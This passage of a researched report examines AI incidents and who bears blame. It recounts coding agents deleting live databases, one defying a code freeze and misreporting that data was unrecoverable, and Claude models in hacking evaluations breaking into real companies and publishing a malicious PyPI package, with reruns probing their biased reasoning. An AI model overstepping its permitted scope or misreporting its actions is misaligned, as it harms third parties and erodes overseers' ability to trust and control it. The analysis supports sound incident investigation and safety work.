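Much of the coverage focused on what Crane called the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the data, the agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane treated this as proof that the agent had ignored its safety rules.

A language model writes such an answer after the event, from the question and whatever is already in the conversation. Live Science notes that agents can be sycophantic, adjusting their answers to please the user. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asks how anyone could expect such a chatbot to assign blame accurately. The agent would probably have apologized to an upset customer whether the main fault lay with the model, the approval settings or the host.

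The agent also confessed to more than the evidence it gave supports. The rule it quoted forbids destructive "git" commands, which alter the stored history of a program's code, but deleting a storage volume at a hosting company is not a git command. The agent may have broken the spirit of the rule, but whoever wrote the rule may also have failed to foresee this kind of accident. The agent also had no way of knowing that Railway's website had a delay that its programming interface lacked.

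Investigators could still check parts of the confession. A complete log would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before it sent the command. Any of the model's reasoning that Cursor saved from before the deletion would be better evidence than an explanation the model wrote afterwards.

### Who could use the lesson from PocketOS

Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions ordered by programs and to the deletion of backups. Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent couldn't complete alone. The delay is probably the better fix, because it lets programs that delete storage for good reasons keep working and lets customers undo a mistake, whoever made it. Railway also didn't have to find out why the agent had sent the command, just as Airbus could rewrite its flight software without learning why a data unit had failed.

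The delay protects against only one way of losing a database. Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, lost data through a command that erases tables inside a database but leaves the storage volume in place. The delay wouldn't have prevented that loss, but Railway's account of the PocketOS accident was still useful to this customer, who was outside the dispute and cited it when asking staff to search the off-site copies.

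Other customers saw Crane's accusation before Railway's explanation. After reading Crane's post, sungkhum asked on Railway's forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, whether the company would fix the weaknesses. Someone replied that deletions now had a two-day grace period, and another user had already added an extra backup after reading the post. Railway's account was partly an advertisement. Abdelwahab recommended the company's official connection for AI tools and wrote that the connection's fixed set of tools made it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent can misuse a tool it has permission to use.

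Cursor changed its product too, though it hasn't tied the change to PocketOS. In May 2026 it still told users that they used automatic approval at their own risk. By August, its new default mode ran pre-approved commands, isolated others where it could, and had a second language model allow or block the rest. This mode might have stopped the deletion, but it wouldn't necessarily have kept the agent from finding the token, because Cursor says the agent can still read files outside the project folder without asking.

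People outside these companies had to rely on less careful records. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, mentions the broad token, the recovery and the repairs. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, omits Railway and the recovery, and classifies the car-rental software as real estate. Leib mistakenly describes Cursor as Railway's product. A hosting company that read only the OECD entry would have no reason to check its own deletion rules.

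### The Model Context Protocol and the "expected" behaviour

The dispute over the Model Context Protocol (MCP) began with a security warning, not an accident. MCP is a standard way of connecting AI models to other software, such as databases. Anthropic created it in late 2024 and donated it to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025. Anthropic still maintains the official software kits developers use to build MCP into their products, according to *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* (Tom's Hardware).

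These kits let an AI product start another program on the same computer, and they run whatever start command the product gives them. If outsiders can influence that command, they may be able to take over the computer. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that its researchers had run commands on six live services.

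OX Security repeatedly asked Anthropic to fix the problem at the source, for example by adding a list of permitted commands to the official kits, but Anthropic declined. OX quotes only the word "expected" from Anthropic's reply. It paraphrases the rest as saying that the design is a secure default and that developers are responsible for checking the commands their products pass on. Tom's Hardware relied on OX for Anthropic's position, so the public knows Anthropic's reasoning mainly through its critic. OX also reports that Anthropic didn't object to publication.

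There is a good argument for Anthropic's position. A kit that starts programs can't detect whether a developer or a stranger wrote the start command, but the company that builds the product can find out. MCP's published security guidance tells companies that offer one-click setup to show users the exact command and get their consent before running it. A software developer commenting on the Tom's Hardware article added that an attacker who supplies a malicious plug-in controls both the command and the program it starts. If the kit restricted the command, the attacker could put the harmful code in the program instead.

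This argument is weaker for products that let outsiders change the command through a web page, because those attackers may not control any program on the computer. A restriction in the kit could block at least some of them, but OX's researchers got round a list of permitted commands in one product and other protections in another. OX sells security software and announced new protections for its customers alongside the findings, so it had a commercial reason to describe the problem as large. The figure of 200,000 servers is an upper estimate, and one developer can account for many downloads.

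Still, the "by design" answer left each affected project to make its own repair, and OX counted more than 200 such open-source projects. OX's list of ten products marks three as patched, six only as reported to their makers, and one as having a warning. The unrepaired products included Windsurf, a coding tool that could be attacked without any action from the user.

Anthropic could have made the restricted version the default and let developers turn the restriction off if they needed arbitrary commands. Developers who had never thought about the danger would then have been safer. However, some existing products would have stopped working until their makers changed a setting, which is a real drawback for a widely used standard.

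The answer also affects who hears about the problem later. Security researchers give each publicly known flaw an identifier, which automatic scanners use to warn developers about faulty components. The identifiers in OX's list all belong to downstream products, not to Anthropic's kits, so if a new product makes the same mistake, a scanner that checks the version of its kit will not flag it. A component maker that calls a behaviour intended has fewer defects to announce, as does one that sets narrow conditions of use.

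In the PocketOS case the missing facts were in private logs, but in the MCP dispute anyone could inspect the code. OX and Anthropic mostly agreed on what the kits did but disagreed about whose job it was to prevent the harm. More evidence about the code wouldn't have settled that disagreement.

### Replit, Amazon and FoloToy

Nine months before the PocketOS accident, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a customer, the technology investor Jason Lemkin. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning that the agent was not to change anything. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded, which is another reason not to rely on an agent's account of its own accident.

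Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and didn't argue that Lemkin had used the product wrongly. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Other companies could have copied both measures. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but its agent found a token that worked in both the staging and live environments. A company whose only lesson from Replit's accident was to keep test data separate could still have had an accident like PocketOS's.

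Amazon blamed its own staff for an outage linked to Kiro, its AI coding tool. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro had deleted and recreated part of a live system in December 2025, interrupting an Amazon Web Services (AWS) product for 13 hours. Amazon called the incident "user error, not AI error", because an engineer had broader permissions than intended, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It also said the interruption had affected only one service in one region.

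Permissions explain why Kiro could delete the system, but not why it did. A human engineer with the same permissions might have chosen a smaller fix. Amazon made the tool, employed the engineer and ran the service, so no other company could examine the logs or offer a different account. The public heard about the outage only because employees spoke to a newspaper. Amazon did say it had begun requiring a second person to review access to live systems. Other companies can copy that safeguard whether the engineer or Kiro was at fault, but they learned little about how often Kiro proposes such drastic changes.

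In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG published tests of Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model. The bear had told testers where to find knives and matches and had discussed sexual topics. OpenAI treated FoloToy as the party at fault and suspended it for breaking OpenAI's usage policies. FoloToy withdrew its products for a safety review and put the bear back on sale about a week later, saying it had strengthened its safeguards.

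The suspension quickly stopped one company's access but didn't explain the failure. PIRG had noticed that safeguards in AI toys weakened during longer conversations. The cause could be the model, the toy maker's instructions or both, and other toy makers using similar models needed to know which. Suspensions also give customers a reason to keep quiet, since a toy maker that finds its bear giving dangerous advice may hesitate to ask the model provider for help if it expects to lose access to the model.

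### The disputes compared

| Case | Who blamed whom | Who held the evidence | What became public | What changed | Could others use the lesson? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, 2026 | PocketOS blamed Cursor and Railway, while Railway blamed the agent and its token but admitted weaknesses | PocketOS and Railway, probably also Anysphere | Customer's account and Railway's explanation, but no full agent log | Railway delayed deletions | Yes for hosting companies, less for makers of models and coding tools |
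| MCP, 2026 | OX blamed Anthropic's design, while Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" | Anyone could inspect the code | The weakness and a list of affected products | Some products added repairs, but Anthropic declined to change the design | Yes, but each project had to act |
| Replit, 2025 | The customer blamed Replit, which accepted responsibility | Replit and the customer | The customer's posts and Replit's planned repairs | Replit separated development and live databases | Yes, though separation alone wouldn't have saved PocketOS |
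| Amazon's Kiro, 2025 | Employees pointed to the AI tool, while Amazon blamed user error | Amazon | Press report and Amazon's reply | Amazon required a second review of access | Partly, because the agent's behaviour stayed unexplained |
| FoloToy, 2025 | OpenAI blamed FoloToy for breaking its policies | PIRG had its test results, and the companies had any other logs | PIRG's findings, but no joint explanation | FoloToy reviewed its safeguards | Little, because neither company explained which safeguard failed |

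These five cases are not a representative sample, so they can't show how often companies blame each other or repair a fault. They leave out private settlements and over-represent sudden, visible failures compared with errors like the wrong QRISK2 scores. They also over-represent software developers compared with other customers, because developers often describe their problems on social media.

Publicity may also have made the repairs faster than usual. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the end of April, according to Leib. Lemkin was a well-known investor. The Railway customer who erased a database by accident had no such audience, and was still asking staff to pass the request to an engineer.

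## Can anyone tell whether the model or the system around it failed?

After an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, several companies each held part of the evidence, and none published enough to show how much the model had contributed. Three months later, Anthropic faced a similar question about its own models. It had far better evidence, because it had full transcripts and its researchers could run the models again, but its answer still changed between July and September 2026.

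### Tests that reached real companies

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can attack computers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a machine on a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, a security testing company, builds such exercises for several AI companies. In this case, it supplied much of the harness, including the simulated network, and Anthropic supplied the models and their instructions.

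Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but the machines in Irregular's environment could reach the internet. Each company blamed a misunderstanding between them, and neither noticed it until Anthropic searched its old transcripts in late July. By then three Claude models had entered real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find its flag and, in four separate runs, attacked a real company that had almost the same name as the fictional target.
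- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model lost its target when the exercise shut the machine down. It went looking for another and broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped after it came across the company's name.

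In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An alignment failure would mean that the model itself behaved in ways its developer didn't want. Anthropic reasoned that the models had followed their instructions while holding a false belief about where they were. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three, a research model, had stopped by itself. But it said that the lengths to which Mythos 5 had gone fell short of ideal behaviour and that more training was needed.

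### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

On 9 September Anthropic published a reassessment in which it found the models' behaviour misaligned in two ways. They had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue (Anthropic calls this biased reasoning), and they had kept pursuing the task when doing so could cause harm (it calls this recklessness). Anthropic also regretted making strong claims about what the models believed when its only evidence was what they had written.

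The July search had covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while preparing files for METR, an outside research group it had asked to investigate. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered a third party's system. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious.

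The fourth incident doesn't clearly fit either diagnosis. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's part of the harness stopped the command from working. It tried to end the exercise seven more times. It also broke into a stranger's machine, and nothing in its written reasoning addressed whether it had permission. Anthropic found this case less worrying than the others. The case mattered mainly because it showed that the first search had been incomplete, and that preparing evidence for an outsider can uncover things an internal review has missed.

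The diagnosis changed mostly because of new experiments on the incidents Anthropic already knew about. In one, researchers took each reply that Mythos 5 had received from the computers it contacted and showed it, without the rest of the transcript, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly made that judgment after about 1 in 100 of its actions. It could recognise the evidence, but it interpreted the same evidence differently once it was deep in the task.

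The researchers also reran parts of the transcripts with edited evidence, to see which changes would have altered the outcome:

| Model | What the researchers changed | Result in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real, just before it settled on its plan | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before |
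| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that it was contacting a live machine on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| Mythos 5 | Reminded it which systems it was allowed to attack | It stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came last, but in only 40% if the reminder came three steps earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | It still engaged with the company's site in about two thirds of reruns |
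| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the site that access was not permitted | The rate fell from 69% to 23% |
| Research model | Nothing, from the point where it had originally stopped | It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns |
| Research model | Offered it a way to give up without penalty, when its target first shut down | It gave up every time |

The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had found reassuring in July, was therefore partly luck. The reruns also show that no single description fits all the models. Opus 4.7 acknowledged that the company was real but assumed it had permission, so it changed its behaviour in response to evidence about permission but not evidence about reality. Mythos 5 responded only to conclusive evidence.

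These experiments have limits. A rerun that starts halfway through a transcript includes everything the model has already done, and models tend to continue as they began. Another model also had to simulate the replies from outside computers. When researchers stopped a transcript to question the model, its answers depended on how they phrased the question. Anthropic's tools for examining a model's internal activity provided only weak evidence that Mythos 5's stated confidence differed from its internal state.

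To test the models from the beginning, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The rates for the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were 21% and 22%, so Mythos 5 was an exception rather than part of a steady improvement. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the AI system that ran the exercises was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In the runs where models did serious harm, they had also written, this time correctly, that the situation was fake in some way.

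A separate incident gives better evidence that the model mattered. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had deliberately allowed internet access in its own exercise and named the networks that the models could attack. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Mythos 5 nevertheless created false identities and planted malicious code in a real software project. The misunderstanding with Irregular can't explain that. The harness may still have contributed. OpenAI (2026), one of whose models also exceeded the limits of the exercise, said that AISI hadn't told the models how they were allowed to use the internet.

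AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about why newer models did better in reruns of AISI's incident, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have had better training or may have noticed that they were being evaluated. If they noticed, the reruns are weak evidence of how they would act in a real system.

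### Irregular's view of the models

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular focused on the exercise whose company name matched that of a real company. It wrote that this incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model's capabilities or behaviour. The real company's site lacked several common protections, so most leading models could break into it easily.

That is a good reason to think the break-in required no special skill, but it doesn't explain why a model tried to break in when, by Irregular's own account, the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation. Irregular's judgement also covers only the exercise it chose to discuss, not what Mythos 5 did on PyPI, which Anthropic considers the most serious of the four incidents.

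Irregular could test its claim better than anyone else because it ran the same exercise with models from several companies. If it published how many times each model attempted the exercise and how many times each attacked the real company, others could see whether the models differed. There might be too few incidents to be sure, since Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but the counts would still show whether one model accounted for most of the incidents.

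### The repairs each diagnosis called for

The two diagnoses led to different work, much of it at different companies:

| What failed | Repair | Who makes it | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test environment | Check every route to the internet before a test, and watch the logs while it runs | Irregular and Anthropic | Outsiders whom any model might reach from that environment |
| The choice of a fictional name | Check before each run that no real company or website uses it | Irregular | Owners of similar names |
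| The instructions | State which systems the model may attack, and give it a working way to stop | Anthropic and Irregular | Outsiders, as long as the model follows the instructions |
| The model's training | Remove flawed training tasks, and reward the model for stopping when a task is impossible | Anthropic | People affected by the model in any product or test |
| Anthropic's tests before release | Include exercises with no permitted solution and mixed signs of what is real | Anthropic | Users of later models |

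If Anthropic had kept only its first diagnosis, it would have secured the tests but had less reason to examine how it had trained Mythos 5. When it examined the training, it found no single root cause, but it did find that its choice between two versions of the model had probably made matters worse. One version's training had included a few tasks designed to teach it to respect boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic worried that these tasks made the model lazy and released the other version, which its staff found much more usable. Its safety tests had shown only a small difference between the two.

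Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more tasks of this kind. The resulting model's reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Neither Irregular nor the companies the model attacked could have discovered any of this. An outside investigator with perfect records of the incident would have seen what Mythos 5 did but not the training decision behind it.

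The first diagnosis was still useful because sealing the environment would have prevented all four incidents, whichever model was in it, and Anthropic could stop the tests within a day. Retraining takes much longer, and the newer models' results show that retraining hasn't removed the problem. Both repairs were necessary because the model will later work in environments that Irregular didn't build.

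### One supplier's fault in four announcements

On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from the same testing environment. OpenAI published its own account on 4 August and attributed the incident to a misconfiguration.

Two days later, Meta said that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service, in an incident similar to those at other companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Moon's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (2026) reported that Meta attributed the incident to a mistake by its testing partner.

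On 7 August Martin reported that Irregular called the three companies' incidents "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but declined to say whether other customers were affected. Google, another customer, had known about break-ins by its Gemini model since the end of July but thought they didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Irregular later said it had timed its own report to follow its customers' public comments.

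Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argued that four companies losing control of four models would suggest a problem with the models, while one badly configured test environment suggests a problem with managing a supplier. The point about the supplier is right, but Anthropic's reassessment shows that the shared cause didn't rule out a problem with the models as well. It may even have made such a problem easier to miss, because each company had a true explanation that placed the fault outside its own product.

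Google said that its model, Gemini, had stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and that Google didn't consider the behaviour misaligned, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Anthropic had said much the same about its research model in July, before reruns showed that the model usually didn't stop. Gemini may be more reliable, but one decision to stop can't establish that, and Xinhua's account of Google's statement mentions no reruns.

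Announcing the incidents separately hindered public understanding more than it hindered repairs. Irregular disabled the exercise for all its customers, and in its first announcement Anthropic had urged other companies to search their own transcripts. But for seven weeks outsiders could not count the incidents or compare how different models had behaved in the same exercise. By early August the public knew that three companies' cases shared one fault, but did not know that Google had a fourth case with the same fault.

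### What an investigator needs, and who has it

Most accidents with AI products will leave less evidence than Anthropic had. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an investigation requires and sorts possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how companies built the agent, including its training and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the situation, including the task, the available tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, though the term doesn't imply that the agent has a human mind.

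One accident can have all three kinds of cause. In the Mythos 5 case, the missing training was a system factor, the open internet connection was a contextual factor, and misreading the evidence was a cognitive error. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the categories can blur, and recommend choosing whichever one helps identify a fix. Classifying causes this way is more useful in a dispute than asking whether "the AI" or "the user" was at fault, because each kind of cause requires particular evidence.

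In a typical AI product, several companies hold that evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | Who usually holds it | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and record of changes | Whether an update altered the model's behaviour | Model provider | The provider replaces the model under the same name or withdraws the old version |
| Instructions | Whether the model broke a rule or never received one | Each company has its own | Someone edits them after the accident and keeps no copy |
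| Tool calls and the replies | What the model did and what information it had | Integrator, and the company that runs the tool | Either company deletes its logs |
| Permissions | What the model was able to reach | Deployer, sometimes the integrator | The deployer tightens them after the accident without recording the old settings |
| The model's answers and written reasoning | How it appeared to interpret the situation | Provider, and the integrator if it receives them | Deletion deadlines or an agreement to store nothing |

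Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the model version, a description of its tools, and logs with private details removed. Companies should keep the complete logs and give them to investigators who need them. Investigators may also need access to the same version of the model in the same software to test what would have happened under other instructions, since the logs only record what did happen.

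The retention periods that Ezell and colleagues describe would often be too short. In 2025 Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policy. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered to store nothing for approved customers unless the law required it. Anthropic found the January incident in August because it still had the transcripts of its own tests. If a customer's agent had done the same thing under the 30-day rule and nobody had noticed, Anthropic would have deleted its copy by March.

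Companies have good reasons to delete logs. The clinic's booking assistant handles patients' names and illnesses, and a hospital may refuse to use a product that stores them at another company. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for a standard period, extending it when an accident needs investigation, and storing logs longer for riskier uses such as financial decisions. An extension helps when people notice an accident at once, such as a deleted database, but not with errors like the QRISK2 scores, which went unnoticed for years. To help investigate such errors, a company could keep the model version, settings and instructions, which usually contain little about any patient, much longer than the conversations.

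### When the model changes without notice

An unannounced update can remove the most important evidence, the model that was running when the failure happened. If the software firm in the clinic's case tries to reproduce the cancellation a month later, it may be testing a different model under the same name, just as GM's old and new ignition switches shared a part number.

The provider's own records may not settle the matter either. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. As Ezell and colleagues recount, OpenAI knew exactly what it had changed but could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. A record of changes helps investigators identify possible causes, but they still have to test the changes separately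 and together.

Users could easily see that GPT-4o had changed, because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations. An update that makes a rare failure slightly more common is much harder to detect. Suppose the old version fails once in 10,000 runs and the new one fails twice in 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the software firm would need about 235,000 runs of each version. The firm is unlikely to run that many tests after every update, even if it knows about the update. It would be much easier for the provider to announce the update and keep the old version available for comparison.

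### Failures too rare to reproduce

When a customer reports a failure, a provider will naturally try to reproduce it. If the model fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a model that fails once in 10,000 runs, the results are:

| Number of test runs | Chance that none of them fails |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
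| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |

If a fault makes a model fail once in 10,000 runs, a provider that tests the model 1,000 times will usually find nothing. Someone who gave the fault a 50% chance of existing before the test should still give it about a 47.5% chance after 1,000 clean runs. It takes about 30,000 clean runs to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

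The rate in Anthropic's own tests was of similar magnitude. The July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Irregular adds that the failures usually came after hundreds of steps, so even many short tests could have missed them.

Makers of physical parts have the same problem with "no fault found" results. Suppose a car's control unit malfunctions about once in 200 hours of driving. If the maker tests a returned unit for two hours, it will pass about 99% of the time, even if the test bench reproduces driving conditions perfectly. If the fault appears only when the unit is hot or shaking, and the bench is cool and still, the unit will always pass. The aircraft data unit in the Qantas 72 accident was an extreme case, with a failure rate of about once in 43 million hours. In a dispute, a maker can truthfully report that the part passed every test, and the integrator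 may wrongly conclude that the part was sound.

A deployer may see a model failure too rarely to recognize it as one. A clinic that uses its assistant 1,000 times a month would expect a one-in-10,000 failure about once every ten months, and might blame chance or the receptionist. A provider that handles ten million similar requests a month for all its customers would expect about a thousand such failures a month. Only the provider is likely to see a pattern, but it usually depends on deployers to tell it which answers caused harm. If it has agreed to store nothing, it can't look back for similar cases after the first report arrives.

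Investigators can get around these numbers by finding the conditions that make the failure common. The Therac-25's maker couldn't reproduce the fatal overdose until a hospital physicist explained how quickly the operator had typed. Anthropic likewise restarted the models just before their worst decisions, or gave them exercises they couldn't complete within the rules, instead of waiting for another failure in 23,500 runs. It then needed only a modest number of runs to see differences.

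The companies in the clinic's dispute could do the same if they had kept the full record of that afternoon. They could replay the receptionist's request 1,000 times with each version of the model, with and without the check in ordinary code that the software firm had left out. Suppose they counted these cancellations of urgent appointments:

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Old version of the model | 20 | 0 |
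| Updated version | 80 | 0 |

The software firm could then correctly say that the update had made the failure four times as likely, and the provider could correctly say that the check would have prevented every case, including those the old version would have caused. The results wouldn't settle who should pay, but they would show that the provider should correct its update and warn its other customers, and that the firm should add the check. The firm could run the bottom row itself while the updated version remained available. It would depend on the provider for the top row, and the provider may already have withdrawn the old version.

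## What must model providers and deployers report, and to whom?

Model providers depend on their customers to tell them which answers caused harm. In July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that required AI companies to report serious accidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed similar laws. Under the European and American laws, companies report to public authorities, which generally don't have to tell other companies that use the same model.

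Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI assistant that ranks arriving patients by urgency. A software firm built the assistant on a model it rents from a provider. The provider changes the model without announcing it, and the assistant begins to underrate some symptoms of sepsis. It puts one woman near the bottom of the list, and a nurse accepts the ranking. By the time a doctor sees her, she needs intensive care. The hospital blames the assistant, the software firm blames the model, and the model provider says the nurse should have checked.

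### The duties and their dates

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for finished AI systems and another for the models inside them. It calls the integrator, here the software firm, the "provider" of the system. Most of the rules for systems cover only those the Act classifies as high-risk, either because of how people use them or because they belong to a regulated product. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use but not appointment booking, so the clinic's assistant would probably fall outside these rules even though its mistake put a patient in hospital.

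Under the Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a condition that requires or prolongs a hospital stay as serious harm to health, so the triage accident would qualify. California and New York use a narrower term, "critical safety incident".

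| Law | Who reports to whom | What they report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system tells the integrator, then any importer or distributor and the national authority | Serious incidents | Immediately | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Integrator of a high-risk system tells the national authority | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | August 2026 on paper |
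| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with "systemic risk" tells the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
| SB 53, California | Developer of a frontier model tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Developer of a frontier model tells a state office | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |

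The New York deadline comes from Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*. In Europe, a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines. Model providers that sign it have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

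The two dates for Article 26 come from an amendment reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU lawmakers delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

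EU lawmakers did not postpone Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires serious incidents to be reported, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply yet. An integrator could therefore argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027, and would probably be right.

Even then, products already on the market stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment doesn't settle whether a model provider's update counts as a significant change to the software firm's product. If it does, an unannounced update could bring the product under the law without the firm knowing.

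Article 53 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires model providers to give integrators documentation on a model's capabilities and limits, and to keep it up to date. It doesn't require providers to tell one integrator about an accident in another integrator's product.

### The triage accident in Europe

Suppose the accident happens after December 2027 and the assistant isn't a medical device. Under Article 26 and the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, this would follow:

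1. The hospital tells the software firm at once, and then the national authority that supervises AI products.
2. The software firm reports to the same authority as soon as it finds a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. Its first report may be incomplete.
3. The firm investigates, assesses the risk and takes corrective action.
4. The authority has seven days from the firm's report to take appropriate measures, and immediately notifies the Commission.

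The model provider must report separately to the AI Office if its model carries systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But neither Article 26 nor Article 73 requires anyone to tell the model provider about the accident. Signatories of the code promise to look for incidents and to make it easier for customers to report them. A provider may still never learn that its update harmed someone if the software firm doesn't tell it.

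The amended Article 25 could help, because it requires the software firm and the model provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply with the Act. That should cover what the firm needs for its investigation, such as a record of model versions, and a company that ignores this duty can be fined. The agreement must also be in place before anyone knows which side the records will favour. But its value depends on what the two companies write into it, and a small software firm has little power to demand more than the provider's standard terms.

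The rule on preserving evidence has a gap at the same point in the supply chain. The software firm, as the integrator, must tell the authority before it alters its system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. Under the Commission's draft, alterations include software updates and changes to log files. Because this duty falls on the integrator, a model provider that withdraws the old version of its model a week after the accident can remove the best evidence without clearly breaking the rule.

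Many triage tools are medical devices, for which Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The software firm would report the woman's injury under the EU's medical device law instead. That law requires a manufacturer to report an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health within ten days, even if the manufacturer isn't sure the event is reportable. If the firm then corrects the product for safety reasons, it must notify the hospitals that use it. The medical device law would therefore do more than the AI Act to warn other hospitals that use the same assistant, but not those that use the same model in another firm's product.

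The accident might also be reported to different regulators depending on who built the product. If one company makes both the model and the high-risk system, it generally reports to the AI Office rather than to a national authority. If the same model update caused failures in a model provider's own triage assistant and in a software firm's rival product, the two reports would initially go to different offices. National authorities pass their reports to the Commission, so officials could connect the two if both reports identify the model and its version.

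### The triage accident in California and New York

In California nobody would have to report the accident under SB 53. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, not to hospitals or software firms. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four events it covers:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this results in death or injury
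- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- developers lose control of a model and it causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

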